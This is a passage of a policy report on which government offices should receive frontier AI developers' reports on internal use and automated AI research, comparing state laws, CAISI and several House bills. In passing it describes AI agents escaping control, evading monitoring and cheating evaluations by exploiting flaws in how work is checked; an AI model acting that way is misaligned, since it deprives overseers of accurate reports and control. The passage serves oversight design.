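| Candor | Developers know that the Attorney General may see their summaries | Summaries go to an office that cannot sue over them, but incident reports go straight to one that can |

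New York's office is the better recipient for reports on automated AI research if it uses its power to write rules. It could require every developer to report the same figures, so it would depend less on what each company volunteers. If the office only collects summaries, Illinois will probably learn more once its audits begin, because someone with technical training will have seen the evidence.

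### Why lawmakers chose these offices

The legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act sent incident reports to New York's Attorney General and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. In her signing memorandum, Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," and she negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the new DFS office replaced the Attorney General as the recipient of developers' safety reports to align the law with California's.

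That explains the removal of the Attorney General better than the choice of DFS. New York's closest equivalent to Cal OES was the emergency services division, which the original bill named and the amendments dropped. The legislature's findings give reasons for requiring prompt, standardized reports but none for sending them to a financial regulator. Lawmakers may have valued DFS's experience with supervision and cyber incidents, though that is a guess.

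Illinois lawmakers had competing bills. Senator Mary Edly-Allen's *SB3312* (2026) sent incident reports to IEMA-OHS, while Representative Kimberly Du Buclet's *HB4799* sent them to the Attorney General. Representative Daniel Didech's *HB4705* also had the Attorney General run the reporting channel. Edly-Allen and Didech later sponsored SB 315, which sends incident reports to both offices. This looks like a compromise between their bills.

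In public, the two sponsors argued for safeguards in general. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Edly-Allen spoke of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs." The Daily Herald reported that Didech compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which governments made safer without banning. Preventing catastrophes is a natural reason to involve an emergency agency, but it does not explain why only that agency should receive the quarterly summaries.

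Illinois may revisit its law before the first audits. In the fall of 2026, Pritzker began setting up a group within state government to explore further AI regulation (Szalinski, 2026, *Illinois Governor Creates Cabinet to Explore AI Regulation*).

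## The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The three state offices would have to hire people who understand frontier models. The federal government already employs some at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. NIST develops measurement methods and technical standards, which companies mostly adopt by choice. CAISI tests AI models, including some the public has never used, but it cannot require companies to give it anything.

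### From safety institute to industry contact

The Biden administration set up the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and changed its mandate. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the center to grow, says the new mandate focuses more on national security risks and foreign AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the change. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, said that lawmakers now had to give the center enough resources and authority.

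The center's mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, calls it "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and research on commercial systems. Its evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The center must also guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help the United States dominate international standards. Automated AI research is not among the named risks, though the words "such as" leave room for it. The word "demonstrable" could be an obstacle, because much of the worry about automated research is about what it may lead to.

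The page's title reflects the center's second renaming. In September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*), and CAISI became CAISSI. Most proposals to expand the center predate the change and use the name CAISI.

### What developers already give it

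OpenAI and Anthropic signed the institute's first testing agreements in August 2024. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 strategy. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models.

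CAISI has far more access to developers' models than any state office. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of chemistry if it refuses every question about nerve agents. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part.

Nearly all of this work concerns models that have been released or are on their way to release. The company may well be using an unreleased model internally when CAISI tests it, and the results could show how far the lab's internal models are ahead of its public ones. But they cannot show what work the company gives the model or how often anyone checks that work. Charnock and colleagues proposed four categories for disclosure, and CAISI's tests cover part of one, capabilities. The agreements also support information-sharing, which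 could extend to internal use if a company chose. NIST's announcement does not mention internal use or automated research.

In October 2026, NIST's CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which agents compromise the operator's controls by taking significant actions that nobody told them to take. The definition does not require injury or financial loss, so the attack on Hugging Face, which fell below California's threshold, would probably count.

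One of the ten practices is to notify the government, but companies face no penalty for ignoring it, and it applies only when something has gone wrong. Under this guidance, CAISI could learn that an agent had escaped without learning how much of the lab's research the agent had been doing.

### Staff, money and leadership

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP puts CAISI's funds for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 technical employees if the center spent nothing on computing or contractors.

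The center's leaders have not stayed long. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since also served as the center's acting director.

The White House has meanwhile become more involved with CAISI. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. According to ABC News, two former officials said in November that the White House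 had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally.

CAISI also publishes less than it used to. The administration reportedly told it to stop releasing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Members of Congress began asking about this in August. The center still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft about measuring how much AI improves people's abilities.

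A ban on publishing would not directly affect developers' reports on internal use, which would be filed in confidence anyway. But it does show that political appointees control the center's findings. If a summary alarmed CAISI's researchers, those appointees could decide whether Congress heard about it.

### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, proposes making CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. The company wrote that recursive self-improvement could become the most consequential safety issue of the next decade, and that policymakers can see little of it. Developers would share measurements of their progress toward recursive self-improvement with CAISI. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check those measurements. They would also examine highly capable internal deployments and how well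 companies monitor them, and CAISI would receive their findings.

OpenAI would itself have to file these reports. It proposed more than any of the three state laws requires, because companies would share figures on automated research even if they saw no catastrophic risk in it.

CAISI would need to be a much stronger institution. OpenAI wants Congress to make it permanent and have its director report to the Commerce Secretary or another Cabinet-level official. Under OpenAI's proposal, the center would get hiring rules like those of the federal chip-subsidy program, which could recruit quickly and pay competitively. It would also get access to classified computing systems powerful enough to test frontier models, so that its staff could combine those tests with the government's classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks.

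Other parts of the plan protect developers. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block their release, and a developer could proceed if CAISI missed the deadline. The duty to report incidents covers "deployed models," so a model that escaped control during training might fall outside it. Congress would also preempt state laws on the same risks, which could include California's rule that covers incidents during internal use. OpenAI's position on this last point seems to have moved, since in August it asked California to cover models still in training.

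### Government staff inside the companies

The Institute for Progress would rely more on people than on filings. In May, Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis estimated for the institute that all of CAISI's duties under the AI Action Plan would cost at least $84 million a year, according to IFP's (2026) summary. The largest item was $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. Running the tests and monitoring the field would cost another $13.7 million. The estimate includes no separate item for reading regular reports from developers.

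In August, Fist and Khan applied the institute's thinking to automated research in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They called $84 million and 184 staff a minimum for CAISI, but considered its autonomy and way of working more important than its size. They want CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or Cabinet-level official, and to place staff inside frontier companies to learn about major research projects, internal deployments and attitudes to risk.

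Fist and Khan favor legal mandates on risk management and incidents, but do not recommend one that would make companies disclose how far they have automated their research. The resident staff would have to make up for this by finding out themselves, and they might do it well. In the earlier example, where people check one in five of a model's results, they could see which results were checked and ask the engineers how they chose them.

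Bank regulators keep examiners inside the largest American banks, and have long worried that the examiners will grow too close to the people they watch. Those examiners have a legal right to be there, but CAISI's staff would be at an AI company only by invitation, so the company could keep them out of a meeting.

The plan would also have CAISI sign contracts with companies to support safety work, for example by subsidizing computing for teams that study whether models behave as intended. This could make companies more welcoming to CAISI, but CAISI would then be judging some work it had paid for.

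### Measuring automated research

OpenAI's blueprint depends on measurements that nobody has agreed how to make. It would have CAISI develop them together with the developers, who would also supply the data. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) writes, "Whoever defines the RSI [recursive self-improvement] benchmark defines what counts as dangerous." Khan accepts that CAISI needs the labs' expertise, but wants the center to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

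That objection is serious for any benchmark that would trigger restrictions, but weaker against reporting alone. A company can already work out what share of its research computing goes to autonomous AI, or what share of changes to its training software a human expert reviews. CAISI could collect those figures while researchers debate better ones.

Even simple figures need common definitions. If a model designs an experiment and an engineer starts it with one click, one company might count the experiment as autonomous and another might not. CAISI is better placed to set these definitions than an emergency office or a bank regulator. Its researchers have written about how AI agents cheat on evaluations. An agent can seem to finish a task by exploiting a flaw in how its work is checked, which could inflate success rates like the 46% that OpenAI reported.

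Khan also doubts that the country needs a new industry of private assessors. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could assess them directly, perhaps sooner, and without the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the company they assess. This is persuasive, but about 40 people could hardly do it on top of their present work. Khan warns that new agencies often disappoint when they have to build several unfamiliar functions at once.

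The timing of preemption matters most for internal use. Khan argues that if Congress displaced the state laws before CAISI was ready, neither the state nor the federal system would be working. Cal OES could stop receiving its quarterly summaries before the federal government had designed a form to replace them.

Khan expects CAISI to recruit from AI labs, because few people outside them know how to evaluate frontier models, and notes that the blueprint includes no rules on conflicts of interest or cooling-off periods. Such rules would matter even more if CAISI received confidential reports, because an employee who planned to join Anthropic the next year could be reading OpenAI's account of how it automates its research.

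The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) would address the shortage of experts differently, by having Commerce sponsor a federally funded research center for AI. Its paper *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* argues that CAISI offers a base of expertise, but that no federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth the work requires. The new center could ease the hiring problem, but Congress would also have to decide whether its staff could read companies' confidential reports.

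### Would mandatory reports damage trust?

Developers give CAISI models without safeguards partly because it has no power to punish them. They also benefit, for example from tests by people who know how real weapons and cyberattacks work. If the same staff received compulsory reports, with penalties for false ones, company lawyers might want to approve every conversation. A developer might submit its models later or stop submitting them. Congress could therefore unintentionally weaken CAISI's main advantage over every state office, which is its access to unreleased models.

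But trust gives CAISI only the information that companies choose to share. A developer without an agreement doesn't have to tell CAISI anything, and one with an agreement can still decline to answer an awkward question. Even a well-run company may hesitate to volunteer that agents run most of its experiments if its rivals are keeping quiet, because officials would then focus all their concern on it. Requiring every developer to report would remove that disadvantage.

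Voluntary cooperation also affects how CAISI behaves, because an official who presses a company hard about a bad answer may lose access to its next model. President Trump asked the leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to ABC News. CAISI would be an obvious choice for that job, but it would need the companies' permission.

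The benefits of a short compulsory report would probably outweigh its drawbacks. OpenAI proposed mandatory evaluations and shared measurements, so at least one large developer thinks compulsion and cooperation can coexist, as long as CAISI cannot stop a release. Congress could also separate the two by requiring the reports but giving another office the power to penalize false ones. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill, would send periodic internal-use summaries to the Department of Commerce, according to Fist and Khan.

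CAISI could then test the model described in a report, which no state office can do. Suppose a developer wrote that its unreleased model had never tried to evade monitoring. CAISI could ask for the model and test whether it could evade that kind of monitoring. If it could, the developer's statement would be much less reassuring, because the monitoring might have missed the attempts. But the developer could refuse to lend the model, and under present law CAISI could not compel it to.

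### Promoting the industry while judging it

CAISI does badly on independence because it has an explicit mandate to promote American AI. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed supporting the adoption of AI throughout the American economy as the first of the center's focus areas, and shaping conditions abroad to favor American AI as another. None of the three state laws gives the body that receives reports a similar mandate.

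Supporters of the center mostly do not see this as a problem. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) argues that CAISI has the right focus and lacks only capacity. The focus does give CAISI a reason to want accurate reports, because it is supposed to track the contest with China, and a lab that had automated half its research would matter in that contest. The danger is that officials whose job is to keep the country ahead may respond to such a report by asking how quickly the lab is improving, and be slower to suggest that it pause to check its results.

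The White House's involvement could make this worse. Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the tech industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money. OpenAI and the Institute for Progress had both proposed giving CAISI direct access to someone senior. It now has something close to that, but it still has no permanent director and has not received the larger budget that both plans called for.

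A senior contact is valuable when a report requires action the same day, but does not protect a researcher whose conclusions are unwelcome. Congress could provide some protection by giving CAISI's director a fixed term. It could also require CAISI to brief the relevant committees confidentially each year on the reports' contents, so that warnings could reach Congress as well as the White House.

### The House Science Committee's bill

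The House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill the House Science Committee released in June 2026, would establish the center in law and keep it in NIST, under another new name, for five years. The center's director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The center could also hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the Vice President's.

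The bill authorizes less money than most other proposals, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

| Proposal | Money per year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Current allocation | $10 million | ABC News |
| House Science Committee bill | $20 million | House of Representatives |
| "Limited" center that runs basic tests | $26 million | IFP |
| President's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million | IFP |
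| America First Policy Institute's recommendation | $50–100 million | Fist and Khan |
| "Equipped" center that carries out all its duties | $84 million | IFP |
| Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft | About $100 million | Khan |

The bill strongly protects the confidentiality of what companies give the center, exempting it from the Freedom of Information Act and barring the center from publishing any of it without the company's consent. At present, CAISI would probably have to argue that a report fell under one of that law's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

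Companies would also have very little to fear from being candid. Cooperation would stay voluntary, and the director would have no power to regulate or enforce. No federal, state or local government could use the information a company shared to regulate its related activities. If a developer told the center that a model had evaded the developer's monitoring, the center could perhaps warn another agency, but that agency could not use the warning as the basis for a rule or order for the developer.

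This protection might reach further than its drafters intended. A company could tell CAISI about a problem first, then argue that a state regulator who learned of it later could not act on it. The House of Representatives bill leaves existing reporting duties in place, which suggests that New York could still use the summaries it receives under its own law, though the text does not say so directly. If Congress later made CAISI the recipient of mandatory reports, it would have to decide whether the same protection applied to them. If the protection did apply, the government could learn of a danger from the reports but be barred from responding through regulation.

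The bill also lets the Commerce Secretary study whether to move the center into one of the department's agencies or make it an agency of its own. The study would recommend any further powers and funding the center should have, and the secretary would have to send it to Congress within 30 days of finishing.

Staying in NIST would keep the center among scientists and away from enforcement, an arrangement under which companies have been willing to trust it. Moving to an agency with legal powers could put its testers next to officials who can demand a company's records, but companies might then treat every tester as an investigator. As a separate agency, the center might get more of the secretary's attention, but it would have only the authority Congress gave it. It would keep its promotion mandate in any of these places, since the bill makes continued American leadership in AI one of the center's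 three basic activities. The study is also optional, so a secretary who wanted the center to stay in NIST would not have to begin one.

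## Commerce Department offices with legal powers

CAISI can test unreleased models, but it cannot require companies to give it information. Other officials in the Department of Commerce have legal powers over companies. One of the main House bills of 2026 would keep CAISI as the recipient of reports and give it new authority. Others would send reports to a new Under Secretary or to the Secretary of Commerce.

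### The export-control agency

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of sensitive American technology, almost became the first federal agency to receive regular reports on frontier AI. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order directing the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies training the largest models, and the department gave the job to BIS. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industries that matter to national defense. BIS already used that law to survey manufacturers, so it had experience requiring companies to answer questions and protecting their trade secrets.

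In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to carry out the order. It would have required a company to notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or planned to within six months. BIS would then have sent the company questions about the training, the security of the model weights and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The rule would have applied whether or not the company meant to release the model. It did not single out internal use, but it would have let BIS ask about other risks to national security. BIS might therefore have learned how much of the company's research its models were doing, if an official had known to ask.

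President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and BIS never finished the rule.

### The AI Safety Review Office

In April 2024 Mitt Romney and three other senators listed four possible permanent recipients: a committee of several agencies, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, or a new agency. That December Romney introduced the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which would have made Commerce the recipient and created an AI Safety Review Office there.

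The office would have had a strong staff. Its head would have needed experience in national security, and its employees would have had to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. It could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal federal rules on pay and appointments. Eight other agencies, including the National Security Agency and BIS, would each have lent it at least one employee for a year or more.

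The office could have taken up to 90 days to review a model before release, and could have prohibited the release if the model posed serious chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. But the Senate bill defined deployment as giving access to a model "outside the custody of the developer," so a company whose release was prohibited could still have used the model to build the next one. The evaluations also could not test for other kinds of risk, so the office would have had no reason to measure how well a model did AI research.

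The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

### Three House designs

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would make CAISI's director the recipient of the reports. In July Obernolte introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). That bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would instead send the reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

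Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Under it, developers would report particular events and capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce but would not submit periodic summaries.

| | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Director of CAISI | Under Secretary for AI Security | Secretary of Commerce |
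| Reports on internal use | A confidential channel, with no set schedule | A summary every three months, or on another schedule the Under Secretary accepts | No periodic reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way |
| Automated AI research | Only as a source of catastrophic risk | Only as a source of catastrophic risk | A reportable capability |
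| Express exemption from public-records law | Unclear for internal-use reports | Does not cover internal-use summaries | Covers all reports |
| Main powers | CAISI can order extra audits and refer violations to the Attorney General | The Under Secretary can order extra assessments; the Secretary can suspend internal use | The Secretary can issue subpoenas and fine a developer for failing to report |

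The June draft required CAISI to set up a channel for reports on internal use but did not clearly require developers to use it. The July bill added that requirement. Both require the recipient to review every report from a developer, whereas California's SB 53 does not require anyone to read the internal-use summaries. Both also treat loss of control of a model as an incident even if nobody gets hurt, so an event like the Hugging Face hack would probably have qualified.

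The FRONTIER Act dropped some useful parts of the draft in July. The draft required each large developer to explain publicly how it managed the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model might get around oversight. The Act requires developers only to describe how they decide whether to use a model internally. The draft also authorized three years of funding for CAISI. The Act authorizes no money for the Under Secretary and lets the office charge developers fees only to cover the cost of keeping a register of them.

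The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold also leaves a gap in reporting on internal use. Only a "large" developer has to send summaries, and a developer is large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years. A well-funded company that sold nothing and used its models only to build better ones would not have to send any. ARI's blueprint avoids this by counting spending and computing but not revenue. Obernolte and Trahan could do the same, since a company with no customers may depend on internal use more than its rivals do.

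### What the Under Secretary could find out

The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary a source of information besides companies' own reports. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary. The assessor could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine the company's systems. It would have to cover internal use in its work and would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months.

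The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time to check a finding or follow a significant change in risk. Suppose a developer sent in the earlier example report, in which staff check one in five of a model's results. The Under Secretary could send an assessor to find out which results the staff check and what the model does with the rest. Neither Cal OES nor New York's financial regulator has an express right to do that.

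However, the act does not require the Under Secretary's office to employ anyone who could interpret the answer. It gives CAISI no role, although CAISI's researchers work in the same department. The private assessors would supply expertise, but the developers would pay them, and the office would need its own experts to notice when an assessor was too lenient.

Companies with less revenue or spending than that would not need a licensed assessor. Those that still counted as large would need a yearly audit, but it would mainly check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Smaller developers, including well-funded companies with no revenue, would need neither an assessor nor an audit.

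The Under Secretary also has limited power to ask for more information. The act lets the office require extra information in incident reports and set the format of the summaries, but it does not clearly let the office require a new kind of figure in a summary, such as the share of research computing that runs without supervision. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the Under Secretary's rulemaking authority "narrow." New York's office has a better claim to the power to require new figures, though the act would displace most of New York's law.

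The FRONTIER Act limits access to staff with a specific need to know, but its exemption from the Freedom of Information Act covers only material from the independent assessments. The quarterly summaries are in a different section of the bill, so the department would have to rely on the Freedom of Information Act's general exemptions to keep them from a journalist or a rival. A small amendment adding that section to the bill's exemption would cover the summaries too.

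### The power to suspend internal use

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." Reports to the other recipients discussed so far could not lead to such an order. The order could apply to a single use, so the Secretary could stop a model from running training experiments while letting staff keep using it to write code.

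The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, on a preliminary judgment. The company would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent. A final order would require written findings and would last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on new findings. The company could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in federal court. Violating an order could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

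Orders would also cover models that a company later trained "in substantial part" on the outputs of the suspended one. This rule is sensible because a company could otherwise pass a dangerous model's behavior to a successor with a new name. But it might not cover a successor whose training software the suspended model had written, because that software would not be part of the training data. In automated AI research, a model is more likely to influence its successor by writing training software than by supplying training data.

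The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and catastrophic risk, as in the state laws, means a foreseeable risk of great harm. Under a literal reading, a model that poses such a risk today could qualify even if no disaster was near, though a court might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent." Either way, the example report would not be enough to support an order. Running half of a lab's experiments is not a listed catastrophic harm, so the Secretary would need evidence that the model might escape control or cause another listed harm.

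### Reports that the government may not use to regulate

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is the only one of the three to name automated AI research, which it covers through a capability notice. A developer would have seven days to report evidence that a model can materially speed up or automate the work of building advanced AI, if the developer reasonably believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

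The bill's wording could defeat its purpose, because the model must have shown the ability "when unprompted," and research agents nearly always start with a prompt. If an engineer asks for a better training method and the agent then works alone for two days, the company could argue that the engineer's request means it has nothing to report. Moran may have wanted to exclude abilities that appear only in specially designed tests, and the bill could exclude those explicitly.

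Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in a lawsuit, a prosecution or an administrative case. Federal, state and local governments also could not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it.

There are three exceptions. Agencies could still use a report to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The Secretary could use it to enforce the reporting duty. And the company would remain liable for the underlying conduct if the government could prove its case with information it obtained independently.

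The last exception avoids a weakness in the House Science Committee's bill, which might let a company prevent regulators from using facts by reporting them to CAISI first. Under Moran's bill, an investigator who found the same facts in the company's own records could use them. The investigator would be wise to record where each fact came from, especially if a colleague had read the report.

The first exception is harder to interpret. If the Secretary ordered a company to stop using a model, the order would both prevent a risk and regulate the company. The bill seems to put safety first, since it says the restrictions may not limit the use of information to prevent a risk. But it doesn't give the Secretary the power to issue such an order. If Congress passed both bills, the Secretary could probably use a report made under Moran's bill to support an emergency suspension under Obernolte's.

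### Does power make companies less candid?

A company has a reason to write less when it expects a report to cause it trouble. Under the FRONTIER Act, ordinary fines would probably influence the quarterly summaries more than the threat of suspension, though suspension is more dramatic. A large developer must follow its published safety framework or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Suppose the developer promises in its framework that people will review every important change to the training software, but the reviewers have fallen behind and now check a third of the changes. A frank summary would be a signed admission that the company had broken the law. Its lawyers would prefer a vaguer statement, such as "human review remains a central part of our process."

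They would also have many readers to consider, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive the summaries and then bring their own cases for penalties.

The bill's threat of punishment is a weak deterrent against false or uninformative confidential summaries. Its ban on false statements covers the reports that developers publish but does not mention the summaries. Lying to a federal agency is a crime under a general law, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the company did it knowingly. The sentence about a "central part" of the process is uninformative rather than false.

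Aviation offers some evidence that the choice of recipient affects what people report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a program in 1975 for pilots to report errors and near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA took over as the recipient in 1976. It removes names before sharing what it learns, and the FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Removing names would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots, because there are thousands of pilots and only about five frontier developers. An official who read that a company's agents had run half of its experiments since September could probably guess which company it was.

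The case for a weak recipient is also less persuasive when someone can check the report. A company may be vague with the Under Secretary, but an assessor who has seen the logs will report to the same office within six months. If the company's summary described careful human review and the assessor described a backlog, the Under Secretary would know to question the company. Verification therefore makes up for some of the candor lost when the recipient has enforcement powers, at least at the largest companies.

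A recipient with no power to act might learn a great deal from companies but could do nothing about a growing danger. Moran's bill mostly avoids this problem. The Secretary could warn other agencies or help a company respond to a theft of its model weights, and would have to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. But a report that research had become largely automated might not meet that test, and the 30-day deadline for telling Congress about other reports seems to apply only to follow-up reports.

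The secretary could also learn more than the company first disclosed. The AI Incident Reporting Act allows subpoenas, sworn testimony and inspection of records to check whether a developer has complied, with fines of up to $2 million a day. A company could therefore report a problem safely but be fined for hiding one. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a company takes a risk by admitting that it broke a promise.

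The two approaches are more compatible than their sponsors have made them. Congress could keep the quarterly summaries, the assessors and the power to suspend a model, and add Moran's rule that the government may not use a truthful report to punish the company that sent it. The government could then suspend a dangerous model because of a company's report, but could not fine the company on the basis of that report. Prosecutors could still pursue companies that ignored their frameworks and then confessed, using independent evidence from the yearly audit. Some companies would still withhold information for fear of suspension, but that drawback is worth accepting because a government that learned of an imminent catastrophe could hardly promise to do nothing about it.

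### Independence inside Commerce

By law, the Department of Commerce must foster, promote and develop American commerce at home and abroad. Any office in the department that received the reports would therefore work for a Secretary with a mandate to promote commerce.

The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have had CAISI read the reports, while listing American leadership in AI as the center's first purpose and faster adoption of secure AI as its second. The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, improves on this by giving the Under Secretary for AI Security no such goals. But the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would have no fixed term and need no particular qualifications. Under the 2024 Senate bill, the President would have appointed a similar official with the Senate's consent. Confirmation does not stop a President from firing someone, but it lets senators publicly ask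 a nominee what would justify stopping a company's research.

The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before making an emergency finding, but could ignore the advice. The act would also make this process the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from conflicting orders. It would also mean that no other agency could restrict the model on those grounds if the Secretary decided to wait.

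The danger is probably greatest in cases that never become public. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. The Secretary would have to tell Congress about any order within three days, but would not have to explain a decision not to issue one. If the Secretary also had to notify Congress confidentially of each referral turned down, it would be harder to set aside a warning to spare a leading American company the cost of acting on it.

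The Commerce Department's role in promoting industry could also influence routine judgments. Assessors would have to decide whether a company's precautions were "acceptable," which the FRONTIER Act defines as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For a model that does AI research, those benefits could include almost any future discovery, and the department might license assessors who count them generously.

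Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted profitable American sales for the sake of security, but commercial interests can also enter its decisions. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. A Secretary who could suspend a leading lab's research would be under even more pressure to weigh national security against money.

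### Where the proposals stand

None of the House bills is close to becoming law. The Great American AI Act is a discussion draft. A safety group criticized it early on as doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States the global leader in AI. Moran's bill dates from June.

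On June 25, the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's separate bill to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committees, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

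In Senate talks involving Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune, negotiators also considered letting the Secretary of Commerce ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The plan would also have let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) described a role for federal courts.

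A power to request proof would help a Secretary who already suspected a problem. It would work less well as the main source of information about internal use, because the Secretary would first have to know which company to ask and what it was doing. The Secretary would learn this from regular summaries.

On September 10, a bill seemed possible within a week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed about how far the bill should go. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

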